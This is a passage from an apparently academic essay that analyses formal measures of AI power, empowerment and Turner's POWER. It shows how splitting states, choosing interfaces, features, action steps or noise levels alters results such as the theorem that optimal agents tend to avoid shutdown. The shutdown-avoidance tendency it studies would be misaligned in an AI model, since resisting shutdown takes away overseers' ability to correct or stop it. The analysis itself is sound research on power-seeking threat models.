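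An earlier proposal, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), uses many variables to try to rely less on judgement. Armstrong and Levinstein want an AI to leave the world much as it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on. They can't compare exact worlds, because each one either contains the running AI or doesn't, so none is possible in both cases. They therefore group worlds by the values of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI has a low impact if the probability of each group is almost the same whether the AI is on or off.

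With so many variables, no single choice matters much, but Armstrong and Levinstein still have to exclude some by hand. For instance, they exclude the AI's own electricity consumption because it would immediately reveal that the AI was on. They allow the whole county's consumption if the AI's share would be too small to distinguish from noise.

### Power relative to a body

Klyubin and colleagues designed empowerment to depend on the agent's sensor, which is their answer to the complaint that it does. They drew on the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals understand their surroundings in terms of what they can perceive and do there. In *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), they count only the effects an agent can itself perceive, not those that only other agents or an all-knowing observer would detect. Empowerment researchers still take this view. In *Process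 empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) write that the measure covers only the influence an agent can itself sense, and they liken it to the size of the agent's "bubble of autonomy".

On this view, the two maps for the pushable box describe two different robots. Only one can perceive the box, so they have different reasons to approach it. The two barriers in the corridor likewise belong to different robots, so their rankings don't contradict each other.

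The reply would be stronger if bodies and environments also favoured some sensors over others, as they did in experiments that Salge and colleagues report. A simulated agent lives on an endless grid, where the concentration of a marker substance falls with distance from a central point. The agent carries several detectors at fixed positions relative to itself, and its reading is which detector measures the highest concentration. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the candidates and keeps the best, searched for the arrangement of detectors with the highest four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each detector.

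The best arrangement depended on where the agent started. For an agent at the centre, the detectors settled around it, and their exact placement mattered little. For an agent seven or more cells to the right, they clustered roughly where the centre lay. Farther out, they formed a line, and the sensor indicated only a direction. Nobody had programmed this distinction between sensing a location and sensing a direction.

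Salge and colleagues also describe a search over actuators, the parts an agent acts with, in which a great many different arrangements did equally well. The researchers who ran the search suggested that an agent's sensors are restricted because it has to take information in whatever form the environment supplies, but that it can combine almost any set of actions into useful sequences. If this holds more widely, the choice of sensor needs more justification than the choice of actuator.

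These results support the claim that empowerment can distinguish useful sensors from useless ones in a given environment, but they don't show that it can determine the sensor unaided. The experimenters chose the marker, the form of the reading, the number of steps and the penalty for adding a detector. The penalty is essential because a more detailed reading never lowers empowerment, and no sensor gives higher empowerment than a complete log of the agent's actions. Without a penalty or other restrictions on the search, the log would be an optimal design for every starting point. Real organisms use resources to maintain their senses, which is why Salge and colleagues expect fish that live in permanent darkness to lose the use of their eyes. But the size of the penalty then helps to determine the sensor, and it comes from biology or engineering.

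With this qualification, the reply works for an agent's own physical sensors. Whether a robot has a camera is a fact about the robot, so adding one changes the robot as well as its description.

The reply doesn't work when someone selects the variables from outside. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, note that empowerment may cover only part of the world, either because the agent's sensors are limited or because the calculation uses only some of their readings. The mathematics is the same either way, but the agent's body explains the result only in the first case. In their experiments, agents can rearrange the blocks of a world modelled on the game Minecraft. The agents know the complete state of this world, but only their final location counts as an outcome, so a change to the blocks matters only if it alters where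 the agent can go. This is a sensible choice for studying how agents make their surroundings easier to move through, but an agent with the same body and knowledge would get different scores if the blocks counted too.

The simulated ant that Ji and colleagues trained is a similar case. Its policy received all 42 variables whether it went to the middle of the arena or to the ball, so its body can't explain the difference. Even the original box experiment is less clear-cut than the reply suggests. Its sensor gives exact coordinates on an infinite grid, and Salge and colleagues acknowledge in the 2014 paper that early work equated the sensor with the whole state of the world. The only difference between the robot that could perceive the box and the one that couldn't was a line of the model.

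Measuring an agent's power by what it can sense can also leave out effects that matter. Suppose a tenant can open or close the vent of a gas boiler, and so controls the level of carbon monoxide in a flat. People can't smell carbon monoxide, so over the next few minutes the two settings feel the same to the tenant, and the vent adds nothing to the tenant's empowerment. A measure of the tenant's control over their own safety would include the gas. Empowerment also omits, by design, the harm an agent does to people it can't observe. An analyst concerned about those people has to add variables that describe them and justify the selection.

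## Splitting states and the dispute over POWER

The best-known result about POWER concerns switching an AI off. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward avoids settling in any particular end state (a state it can never leave) if it can reach at least two others. Because models of AI agents often represent shutdown as an end state, they concluded that such agents would tend to avoid it. The proof relies on counting states, and a modeller can change the count by describing shutdown in more detail.

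### One shutdown state or nine

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a room whose only exit leads to shutdown. The right path leads to a room with three exits, each leading to a different end state. Every state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

The POWER of each room follows from the average of the largest of k such draws. The largest is at most x only if all k draws are, which has probability xᵏ, so it exceeds x with probability 1 − xᵏ. For a quantity between 0 and 1, adding up these probabilities over all values of x gives the average:

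average of the largest of k draws = ∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = 1 − 1/(k+1) = k/(k+1)

An agent in a room with k exits moves to the best of the k end states and collects that state's reward at every later step. POWER is normalised to a reward per step, so the room's POWER is k/(k+1) for any discount factor.

This gives 1/2 for the left-hand room and 3/4 for the right-hand one. Suppose the agent can leave any one of nine messages on its screen as it shuts down, and the modeller decides to record which one. The single shutdown state becomes nine, the POWER of the left-hand room rises to 9/10, and going left now counts as seeking more POWER than going right.

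The agent's likely choice changes too. If γ is close to 1, the rewards along the way hardly matter, so the agent heads for the end state with the highest reward. Each end state is equally likely to be the best. With four end states, one of them on the left, the best one is on the left with probability 1/4. With twelve end states, nine of them on the left, the probability is 3/4.

| Shutdown states to choose from | POWER of the left-hand room (right-hand room: 0.75) | Chance that the best end state is on the left |
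|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 75% |
| 97 | 0.99 | 97% |

The POWER of the left-hand room rises only if the agent controls which message appears. If the message is random, POWER stays at 1/2, and going left is best for only about 14% of reward functions, because the average of nine randomly drawn rewards is seldom higher than the largest of three.

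The last two columns measure different things, although they rise together here. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is still optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because the extra options that the first action leads to are a detour for most goals.

The effect of splitting doesn't depend on the rewards being independent and uniform, because the theorems don't assume this. For any reward function, they establish what most versions of it favour when its rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with Pac-Man. The player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Dying is the best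 outcome in two of the six possible orders, and surviving is better in the other four.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency grows in proportion to the relative size of the set of outcomes. For a small environment with one shutdown state, their appendix raises the guaranteed share of shuffled versions of a reward function that avoid shutdown from a half to three-quarters. But shuffling moves rewards among the model's states, so splitting a state changes the result. If the ghost outcome were split into four outcomes, and all six rewards were different, dying would be best in two-thirds of the shuffled versions.

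### The unread blog and the red ghost

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, ofer, objected to POWER with an example about a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. The modeller includes this action log in the state, so no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The possible futures form a tree in which every state has the same number of branches, and each branch leads to new states with their own rewards.

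If the tree is infinite, the future from every state has the same structure, so all states have equal POWER. In a finite tree, this is true of states at the same depth. A student in a locked cell would have the same POWER as one with a full bank account, as long as both always had the same number of actions to write about. The commenter concluded that POWER needs a well-chosen distribution over reward functions, because otherwise it depends on arbitrary modelling choices.

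Turner first replied that this was a weird way to model the situation, and that for reasonable models most reward distributions agree about which states have more POWER. That covers changes to the rewards on a fixed list of states, but the blog changes the list. He gave a fuller answer in a post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, which has four steps:

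1. Anyone who trains an agent has to encode its observations and actions. A program that plays Pac-Man might receive game screens and send back numbers that stand for moves. These encodings are the agent's interface.
2. Once the interface exists, the task's own dynamics determine which observation follows each action. This is a fact about the world.
3. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and the latest action, the observations and actions together define an MDP.
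4. A claim about how many states the MDP has is therefore a claim about the interface, and it is either true or false.

Turner's test case is the suggestion that the red ghost that kills Pac-Man might really be "5 googolplex" different end states (a googolplex is 10^(10^100)). He accepts that if the interface distinguished that many versions, and a reward function could give each its own value, optimal players would tend to run into the ghost, because doing so would give them so many choices. But the interface doesn't distinguish them, so the suggestion is false.

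This answers the suggestion about the ghost, but the example also shows how much an ordinary design decision can matter. In the Pac-Man version that Turner and colleagues analyse, the game-over state shows the final board. Deaths at different moments therefore count as different end states, which are among the many outcomes a surviving player keeps open. If the programmers had used one blank screen for every death, these would all be the same end state, whether the player died immediately or an hour later.

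The third step is the hardest to satisfy. Turner and colleagues themselves caution that many real tasks are only partly observable, meaning the latest observation leaves out something relevant to what happens next. Someone then has to decide how much of the past to include in the state. Including all past observations and actions would satisfy the third step, but it would also put an action log into the state, which would bring back the tie.

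### Who chooses the interface

Another commenter replied that Turner had only moved the subjectivity to the choice of interface. Pac-Man could be modeled with just three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and "live happily ever after". Each direction would then lead to one end state, and avoiding the ghost would no longer count as seeking power.

The same commenter doubted that engineers would choose such an interface. Engineers want enough states for the agent to perform well, which rules out the three-state Pac-Man, but few enough to keep the model simple to use, which rules out the blog. The commenter thought there might be no single correct encoding between these extremes, but that the same actions would probably count as power-seeking under the acceptable ones.

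Turner argued that someone who wants to predict an agent's behaviour has to consider the interface its builders will actually give it, and that this is an empirical question. He didn't claim that only one interface was correct. He found it plausible that the choice of interface would make little difference in practice, but said he was not yet arguing for that. The two agreed that a given architecture fixes the states and actions.

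Turner is right that an engineer's decision differs from an analyst's arbitrary choice, because the interface is a fact about the agent, much as a camera is a fact about a robot. But the interface can be a poor guide to what the agent can do. Two companies could build agents for the same job, with the same access to the world, and encode their observations differently. The agents could then have different POWER even though each could bring about everything the other could.

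### The salesperson chatbot

The commenter ofer pursued the objection with the example of a sales chatbot. An episode is one conversation with a customer, and the state is all the text the two have written. It is unclear whether the state also includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer closes the browser window. If it does, the chatbot can always add new text, and POWER with independent rewards is constant.

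Turner agreed but saw no problem. Nothing that happens to the customer changes which strings the chatbot can write, so most reward functions over transcripts don't favour any particular kind of message. The commenter objected that a capable chatbot might still manipulate the customer and take over computers to bring in more money. Turner replied that this objection replaced a model of text with a model of the world. A model that included resources and the possibility of being switched off would have different states, and their POWER could differ.

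So ofer proposed a model whose state records the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, with the chatbot's strings appearing somewhere in it. If different strings always leave different traces, POWER is still constant, even though this world contains money, computers and people. Turner answered that the model is isomorphic to one in which an agent writes strings into numbered slots, one after another. Nobody would expect a general tendency to take over the world in the second model, he argued, so there can't be one in the first.

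The commenter found this hard to accept because anyone can add a small action log to any model without affecting anything else in it, and it would be strange if such a trivial addition removed the general tendency to seek power. A security camera could do the log's job if its recordings were part of the state. Turner thought the camera was different because a robot that has been destroyed can no longer influence what a camera records, whereas the imaginary log keeps recording the robot's choices after the robot is destroyed.

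Turner conceded that the choice of states and actions can determine whether POWER varies at all, and that an action log makes POWER constant if rewards are independent. The commenter conceded that POWER tends to track something real wherever an agent can lose its ability to influence the world, as it can in many real problems, and that POWER may match the ordinary idea of power well in many grid worlds. The commenter also apologised for first describing the chatbot's state as text alone, which had caused much of the confusion.

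Their remaining disagreement was about what "most goals" means. Turner pointed out that reward functions from the model without the log can be carried over to the model with it. These rewards don't depend on the log, so the agent behaves as before. The tendency to avoid shutdown disappears only if every combination of world and log has its own independent reward.

In the fork, all nine shutdown messages would then have the same reward, which would return the POWER of the left-hand room to 1/2 and the chance of going left to 25%. The blog therefore distorts these figures because of the assumption that an agent is as likely to care about the blog as about anything else.

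### Dreamland

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also deliberately splits shutdown, replacing the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. The states stand for harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

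Thorstad restates this in 2026 as a dilemma. Defenders of the theorem can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then teaching agents about Dreamland would be an easy solution to the threat. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the Dreamland states are and value them similarly. But then the number of states no longer matters, and a model's representing shutdown as a single state gives no reason to infer that agents will avoid it.

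Turner's remark about the ghost commits him to the first answer, at least for an agent whose rewards distinguish the states. But it doesn't follow that Dreamland would make anyone safer. The theorem describes the share of reward functions that favour an action, whereas an existing agent has a particular goal. Showing Dreamland to an agent that wants to make paperclips gives it a new option but doesn't make it want to go there. Dreamland would attract agents only if the process that produced their goals gave each of Dreamland's many states an independent reward, and designers with that much control over goals could reward shutdown directly.

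The problem with this defence is that it applies equally to the states outside Dreamland. If adding states doesn't give an agent a reason to enter Dreamland, having many states elsewhere doesn't give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad makes a similar point using his own values. He rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make robbery the better choice, so a crime is the best option in half the possible arrangements. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime is the best option in three-quarters of the arrangements, although he is no more likely to commit one.

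The second answer is more promising. If the agent values similar states similarly, splitting them makes little difference. For example, if nine-tenths of the reward for each of the nine shutdown states comes from a shared draw and one-tenth from a separate draw for each state, the POWER of the left-hand room is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54, compared with 0.90 for independent rewards. The chance that the best end state is on the left is about 27% instead of 75%.

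Thorstad concludes that anyone who gives this answer gives up the counting argument. A defender could instead count kinds of outcome. Shutdown would be one kind however many states it contained, and if the three end states on the right were three different kinds, most goals would again favour going right. But if the agent regards all three as versions of "still running", each side has only one kind of outcome, and most goals no longer favour going right.

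### Rewards that depend on features

Turner developed this kind of count himself. He argued that it is unrealistic to let a reward function assign a separate number to every state, since designers usually reward things they can observe, such as the dots Pac-Man eats or the touchdowns a football program scores. The reward then depends on a few features of the state:

R(s) = α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + …

Here each f is a feature and each α is its weight in the reward function. One can then apply the theorems by shuffling the weights among the features instead of the rewards among the states.

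His example is a small grid with two end states on the left and three on the right. Both states on the left contain a triangle, while those on the right contain circles and stars. Counting states favours the right by three to two. If only shapes matter, the right is favoured by two to one, so the tendency to go right becomes stronger. Splitting a triangle state into a thousand triangle states would not change the count of shapes, and neither would a blog that no feature described.

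The modeller still has to choose the features. Suppose that the two states on the left are red and blue, that all three on the right are green, and that rewards depend on colour. The agent can choose freely among the end states on the side it takes, and each state, shape or colour has an independent uniform reward:

| Reward depends on | POWER on the left | POWER on the right | Chance that the right is best |
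|---|---|---|---|
| The individual state | 0.67 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Shape | 0.50 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Colour | 0.67 | 0.50 | 33% |

The grid and the agent's abilities are the same in every row, but using colour instead of shape reverses the ranking. Splitting a feature has the same effect as splitting a state. If the reward distinguishes large triangles from small ones, and the left has one of each, the two sides tie.

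Turner noted several such effects. A preference of 1,000 to 1 or more for survival can become an even split when the description has only two features. In another of his grids, the features are the agent's coordinates, and the end states are at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Swapping the weights on the two coordinates never turns a preference for one end state into a preference for the other, so the theorem is inconclusive.

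The signs of the weights also matter. In the strategy game StarCraft II, an agent with a positive weight on some resource learns to gather it, while an agent with only negative weights learns to throw its resources away and does not avoid losing.

Turner and Tadepalli apply both approaches to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player explores rooms and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. If every possible final screen has its own reward, the tendency to leave the first room is very strong, because far more screens are possible outside it. They then consider a reward that depends only on how many of each item the player holds, such as 5 points for a sword and 2 for a key. They argue that if the agent can explore the next three rooms, swapping the values of the key and the sword can make it leave the first room when it would otherwise have stayed. This guarantees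 only that at least half of the ways of shuffling the item values favour leaving.

In Turner's summary, structural assumptions about goals "really do matter". In a deterministic world, there is no general tendency to seek power if goals can concern the agent's actions as well as its observations. The tendency is strong if goals can concern any sequence of observations, and moderate if they are rewards for states. Using features deals with the irrelevant detail in the blog and ghost examples, but only because someone has already judged that detail irrelevant.

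### Weighting goals by simplicity

In the chatbot exchange, ofer suggested weighting each reward function by the probability of encountering an AI that pursues it, with more weight on functions that have shorter descriptions. A common rule halves the weight for each extra bit of description.

Such a rule greatly reduces the effect of splitting. Specifying one of nine shutdown messages takes about log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 extra bits, so the goal of shutting down with one particular message has about a ninth of the weight of the goal of simply shutting down. The nine specific goals together weigh about as much as the general one, so recording the messages roughly doubles the total weight of goals that favour shutdown. Recording a million messages would also roughly double it. An action log would matter less too, since ofer expected few simple reward functions to depend on it.

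Turner was not convinced that simplicity would have this effect, because some simple reward functions do refer to the log, such as one that gives reward if the log begins with a certain sequence of actions. He also proved a limited result in the other direction. A program for a reward function that favours shutdown needs only a little extra code to swap some rewards and favour survival instead. If that code takes c bits, the reward functions that favour seeking power have at least 2⁻ᶜ times the total weight of those that don't. If c is 10, this is about a thousandth. Turner considered the bound very loose, but it doesn't show that reward functions favouring power-seeking have most of the weight.

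The length of a description also depends on the language. In a language with a short word for shutdown and long names for everything else, shutting down is the simplest goal. Turner acknowledged that some languages might make goals that avoid power especially easy to express. A modeller who weights goals by simplicity therefore has to choose a language, or find out which goals count as simple in a real training process.

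### Built agents and forecasts

For an agent that already exists, Turner's reply settles whether a proposed list of states is correct, because anyone with access to the code can check what the agent receives and what it can send. An analyst can't add a blog or divide a ghost into a googolplex of states if the interface doesn't distinguish the resulting states.

But the correct list may not make POWER informative. A chatbot that receives the whole conversation also receives its own earlier messages, so its interface contains an action log. If its surroundings respond predictably and nothing can stop it from writing, its POWER with independent rewards is the same with or without access to a bank account. To distinguish the two cases, an analyst has to assume that rewards depend on features such as money, which the interface doesn't show. The training code may show this, as when designers reward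 item counts in a game, but then it usually contains the actual reward function. An average over other functions describes agents that the designers could have trained but didn't.

Forecasts about agents that nobody has built need more assumptions. Turner combines the dynamics of the world with beliefs about what interface the engineers will choose and which rewards they will use with it. In the fork, a forecaster who is sure the interface will have one shutdown state should put the chance of going left at 25%, while one who thinks one and nine shutdown states are equally likely should put it at 50%. The theorems don't determine which forecaster is right about the interface.

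A more general theory of goals doesn't remove this choice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) criticises the earlier theorems for assuming that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards and for relying on particular kinds of environment. Tarsney replaces the MDP with a decision tree and allows any utility function over its final outcomes. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he treats every way of swapping utilities between outcomes as equally likely. This covers many more agents, but it starts from a fixed list of outcomes, so a forecaster still has to decide whether to list shutdown once or nine times.

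Turner later lost confidence in using the theorems for forecasts. In 2023 he described one of his posts about them as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that the reward functions used in training are not the trained agent's goals, and that real agents don't behave optimally. If he is right, someone who knew everything about an agent's interface and training rewards still couldn't tell from them which outcomes the agent treats as different.

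## Action granularity, time steps and numerical resolution

A modeller has to divide up an agent's actions as well as the states of its world. In the five-cell corridor, a robot that chooses freely at each of two steps can reach 3, 4, 5, 4 and 3 cells from cells 1 to 5, so its two-step empowerment is highest in the centre. If the robot must instead hold each action for two steps, it can only go left twice, stay put twice or go right twice. The counts are then 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2, so empowerment is no longer higher in the centre than in the cells next to it.

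### Held actions

Over four steps, holding actions can put the centre behind its neighbours:

| Cells the robot can end up in, starting from | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, free choice at each | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Two steps, one held action | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Four steps, free choice at each | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Four steps, two held actions | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

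A robot that starts in cell 3 and moves two cells at a time can stop only in cells 1, 3 and 5. If it starts in cell 2, it can stop in any cell. This is because the wall stops its move left after one cell, in cell 1, and from there it can reach cell 3. If rewards count only when the robot chooses an action, POWER is also higher in cell 2 than in cell 3. With γ close to 1, it is about 5/6 in cell 2 and 3/4 in cell 3.

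Jung, Polani and Stone saved computing time in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* by holding each action constant for several simulation steps. The steps were very short, a hundredth of a second for example, so a useful look-ahead took many of them. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the computing time grows with the square of the number of sequences. One of their test systems was the acrobot, a two-link robot that hangs from a bar and has a motor only at the joint between its links. It had three possible actions and a look-ahead of 20 simulation steps. Choosing freely at every step would have given about 3.5 billion sequences, whereas five choices, each held for four steps, gave 243.

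The researchers chose the horizon informally, using the shortest look-ahead that produced the desired effect in each task. They warned that the horizon, the step size and the amount of noise interact, and said they knew no better way to set them than trial and error. With these settings, a simulated pendulum swung up and balanced without being rewarded for it. This is good evidence that empowerment can favour the upright position, but the researchers selected at least one setting because it gave this kind of result.

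The choice of actions also mattered. Pushing at full strength in either direction was enough to swing the acrobot up but not to balance it in a handstand, so Jung and his co-authors added a third action, "balance", which ran a controller designed for the handstand. The acrobot then found the handstand and stayed there without a reward. But the "balance" action is useful only very near the handstand, so by adding it the designers had supplied part of the reason for going there.

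Some robots have motors that accept a new command only at fixed intervals, such as every fiftieth of a second. Holding an action between commands is then a feature of the robot, like its camera. These simulations, however, held actions to limit computation, and a faster computer would have allowed shorter holds.

The choice of time step need not make the result arbitrary if the horizon is fixed in seconds. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) calculated the empowerment of a pendulum over half a second, repeatedly cutting the time step to a quarter of its length, and the value converged. It could converge because they also fixed the total strength of the control signal over the half second, so shorter steps only divided the same total more finely. If they had fixed the strength for each step instead, halving the step would have doubled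 the total. And if the robot chose from a fixed list of actions at every step, as in the corridor, shorter steps would multiply the number of possible action sequences.

### Plans and reactions

Most of these calculations are open-loop, meaning the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In a closed-loop calculation, later actions can depend on what the agent has sensed so far.

Suppose one of three lamps lights at random, and each lamp has a button beneath it. The agent then presses one button, and a door opens if that button is under the lit lamp. An open-loop agent must choose its button before the lamp lights, so the door opens one time in three whichever button it chooses. If the sensor reports only the door, the agent's empowerment is zero. If the sensor also reports the lamp, the two readings together give some information about which button the agent pressed, and open-loop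 empowerment is 0.918 bits. A closed-loop agent sees the lamp before choosing, so it can decide whether the door opens, and its empowerment is one bit.

Suppose the agent could instead use an ordinary switch that works as intended 89% of the time, which gives it about half a bit. The switch ranks above the lamps if the agent has to plan ahead and only the door counts, but below them if the agent can react.

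The usual formula for the closed-loop case replaces mutual information with directed information:

I(A→S) = Σₜ I(A₁…Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₁…Sₜ₋₁)

Each term in directed information is the information that the actions so far give about the latest reading, once the earlier readings are known. If an agent reacts to what it senses, its readings influence its later actions. Ordinary mutual information between actions and readings includes this influence, but directed information leaves it out because it should not count as control.

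*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits this definition to Philippe Capdepuy and treats it as the right starting point. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) had used directed information to extend empowerment to agents that react. In 2013, by contrast, Salge and colleagues expected that including feedback would change little in most scenarios but make the computation much harder.

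Closed-loop empowerment over a whole trajectory is never lower than the open-loop, end-state version, because a fixed action sequence is one of the policies a reacting agent could adopt and the end state is part of the trajectory (*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, 2026). But the scores of some states can rise more than those of others, as they can with a finer sensor.

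Without noise, reacting to readings adds nothing, because an agent that knows the dynamics can predict them all. Scoring the trajectory instead of the end point still changes the result. In two free steps, starting from cells 1 to 5 respectively, the corridor robot can follow 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 distinguishable paths, compared with 3, 4, 5, 4 and 3 end points. A sensor that reports the final cell and the last move gives the same counts as the paths. Intermediate readings work much like an action log, and in the corridor they miss only the difference between pushing against a wall and staying still.

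A modeller can also choose which actions and observations to include. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives a general definition with separate time windows for actions and observations. The original version of empowerment is a special case in which the observation window contains only the last observation.

### Keeping only some sequences

*General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2014) describes "impoverished empowerment", which discards most action sequences to limit how many an agent has to remember. The method calculates ordinary empowerment, then sorts the sequences into a fixed number of groups, putting those that lead to the same outcome together. It keeps only the sequence in each group that contributes most to empowerment.

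In one test, an agent on a grid could move in four directions at each of six steps, and the procedure cut the 4,096 possible sequences to four. The remaining sequences typically led to cells that no other sequence reached. Anthony's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, explains that the procedure selects such sequences because every end state contributes equally to empowerment, and sequences that lead to the same end state share its contribution.

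This rule makes the choice of sequences sensitive to duplicated actions. If the agent had a second "north" button, it could go north twice in four ways instead of one. Each of those four sequences would have a quarter of the original sequence's share, so the procedure would be less likely to keep any of them, even though the agent's full empowerment would be unchanged.

A limit on the number of sequences also caps the score. An agent with four sequences can have at most 2 bits. In the corridor, with two free steps, cells 2, 3 and 4 would all score 2 bits under a limit of four, and all five cells would score 1.585 bits under a limit of three. The cap doesn't undermine the original work on impoverished empowerment, which gave up measuring how desirable states were and used the method to pick out useful patterns of action.

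Anthony and his co-authors also describe a safer way to discard sequences. They extend sequences one step at a time and keep one for each state reached, which usually preserves full empowerment. It always does when there is no noise and the sensor reading identifies the state, because what the agent can do next depends only on its current state. Computation then grows with the number of states instead of the number of sequences.

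In another experiment with more drastic cuts, the agent looked 15 steps ahead but kept only 16 sequences after every five steps. It examined 33,792 sequences instead of about a billion. It still found many of the farthest points it could reach, but Anthony notes that some of the surviving sequences ended very close together.

On a grid with four rooms, the four surviving sequences did not reliably lead to different rooms when there was no noise, because without noise two adjacent cells are as different as two cells at opposite ends of the grid. When every move had a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, the surviving sequences spread out through the four doorways. Noise can turn one route into a neighbouring route, which makes nearby end points harder to tell apart and gives the agent a reason to choose distant ones.

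### Measures based on random actions

Anthony and colleagues wanted to capture this nearness without adding noise to the world, so they compared action sequences by what might happen afterwards, treating every possible continuation as equally likely. Two sequences count as similar if an agent that acted at random after each would tend to end up in the same places.

With equal weights, this comparison depends on the number of buttons. A second "north" button would make the agent wander north more often and would change the similarities between sequences.

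The same problem affects any substitute for empowerment that assumes random actions instead of finding the best distribution. Suppose the corridor robot presses each of its buttons equally often, so that its score is the entropy of the next reading. One more "right" button, which does exactly what the first one does, then separates the two ends of the corridor:

| One-step score, in bits | Cell 1 | Cell 5 |
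|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, with one or two "right" buttons | 1 | 1 |
| Random actions, one "right" button | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Random actions, two "right" buttons | 1 | 0.811 |

In cell 1, the extra button makes the two possible outcomes equally likely. In cell 5, it is one more way to push against the wall. The button does not change empowerment, just as the duplicate "stay" buttons earlier did not.

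A score based on random actions is accurate for an agent that acts at random, but it is a poor measure of what the agent could do if it chose its actions.

### Why continuous models need noise

Many quantities, such as position and speed, vary continuously. If an agent could set and read back such a quantity exactly, it could send any amount of information by choosing enough decimal places, so its empowerment would be infinite.

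A computer simulation's limited precision makes the score finite but not useful, because almost every action sequence ends at a slightly different number. Almost every state therefore gets the same maximum score, as it would with a complete action log.

The modeller therefore has to decide how small a difference counts. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* adds random noise to otherwise deterministic simulations and notes that it could represent limited precision in either the actions or the sensors. Too little noise makes every outcome distinct, and too much makes them indistinguishable. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also adds noise to the observations, partly to keep the capacity finite.

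Measured power depends on where noise enters as well as on how large it is. Tiomkin and colleagues point out that a system's dynamics can amplify random disturbances along with the agent's actions. They conclude that comparing states also requires noise in the final observation, which sets how finely end states can be distinguished.

The actions also need a limit, because an agent that could push as hard as it liked could space its outcomes far enough apart to overcome any noise. The standard calculation limits the average square of the control signal, which is called the signal's power by analogy with radio transmission. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that they use this limit because it makes the problem tractable, and that a fixed range of allowed actions would often suit a robot better.

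### How less noise can reverse a ranking

With these assumptions and a system that is approximately linear, the calculation splits into independent dimensions, each of which contributes

½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

The signal is the variance that the agent can produce in that dimension, and the noise is the variance it can't control.

Suppose that in state X an agent controls one dimension with a ratio of 15. Its empowerment is ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits. In state Y it controls two dimensions, each with a ratio of 1, and has ½ + ½ = 1 bit. The modeller now makes the noise smaller, by the same factor everywhere. Cutting its standard deviation tenfold cuts its variance a hundredfold, so the ratios rise to 1,500 in X and 100 in each dimension of Y:

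| Standard deviation of the noise | State X, one dimension | State Y, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 0.28 | 3.81 bits | 3.81 bits |
| 0.1 | 5.28 bits | 6.66 bits |
| 0.01 | 8.60 bits | 13.29 bits |

An agent that maximised empowerment would choose X at the first noise level and Y at the last two, even though its pushes have the same physical effects at every level.

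Salge and colleagues report a similar reversal for a simulated pendulum. They changed the limit on the control signal instead of the noise, but only the ratio of the two matters, so a stronger signal has the same effect as less noise. With a weak motor, the best strategy puts all the power into the one direction where a push has the most effect. With a stronger motor, the best strategy also uses a second direction, which favours different states. In some of their maps, a stronger motor created a new ridge of high empowerment around the hanging position, and the pendulum stayed there instead of swinging up.

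They interpret this as sensible behaviour. A weak agent has to place itself carefully to keep its options open, whereas a strong one can rest because it can force its way wherever it needs to go. This is a good explanation when the motor's strength is known. It doesn't help when someone has added noise only to keep the answer finite, since the same reversal can then happen without any change to the agent.

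### What remains as the noise shrinks

One might hope to avoid the choice by letting the noise shrink towards zero. The scores all grow without limit, but they grow in a regular way. When the noise is small, the 1 in the formula hardly matters. Writing g for the signal variance and σ for the standard deviation of the noise, each dimension contributes about

½ log₂ g + log₂(1/σ)

Every tenfold cut in σ therefore adds about 3.32 bits for each dimension the agent can control. Each cut adds about 3.32 bits in state X and 6.64 in state Y, so Y's value must eventually exceed X's, however strong the agent's control is in X.

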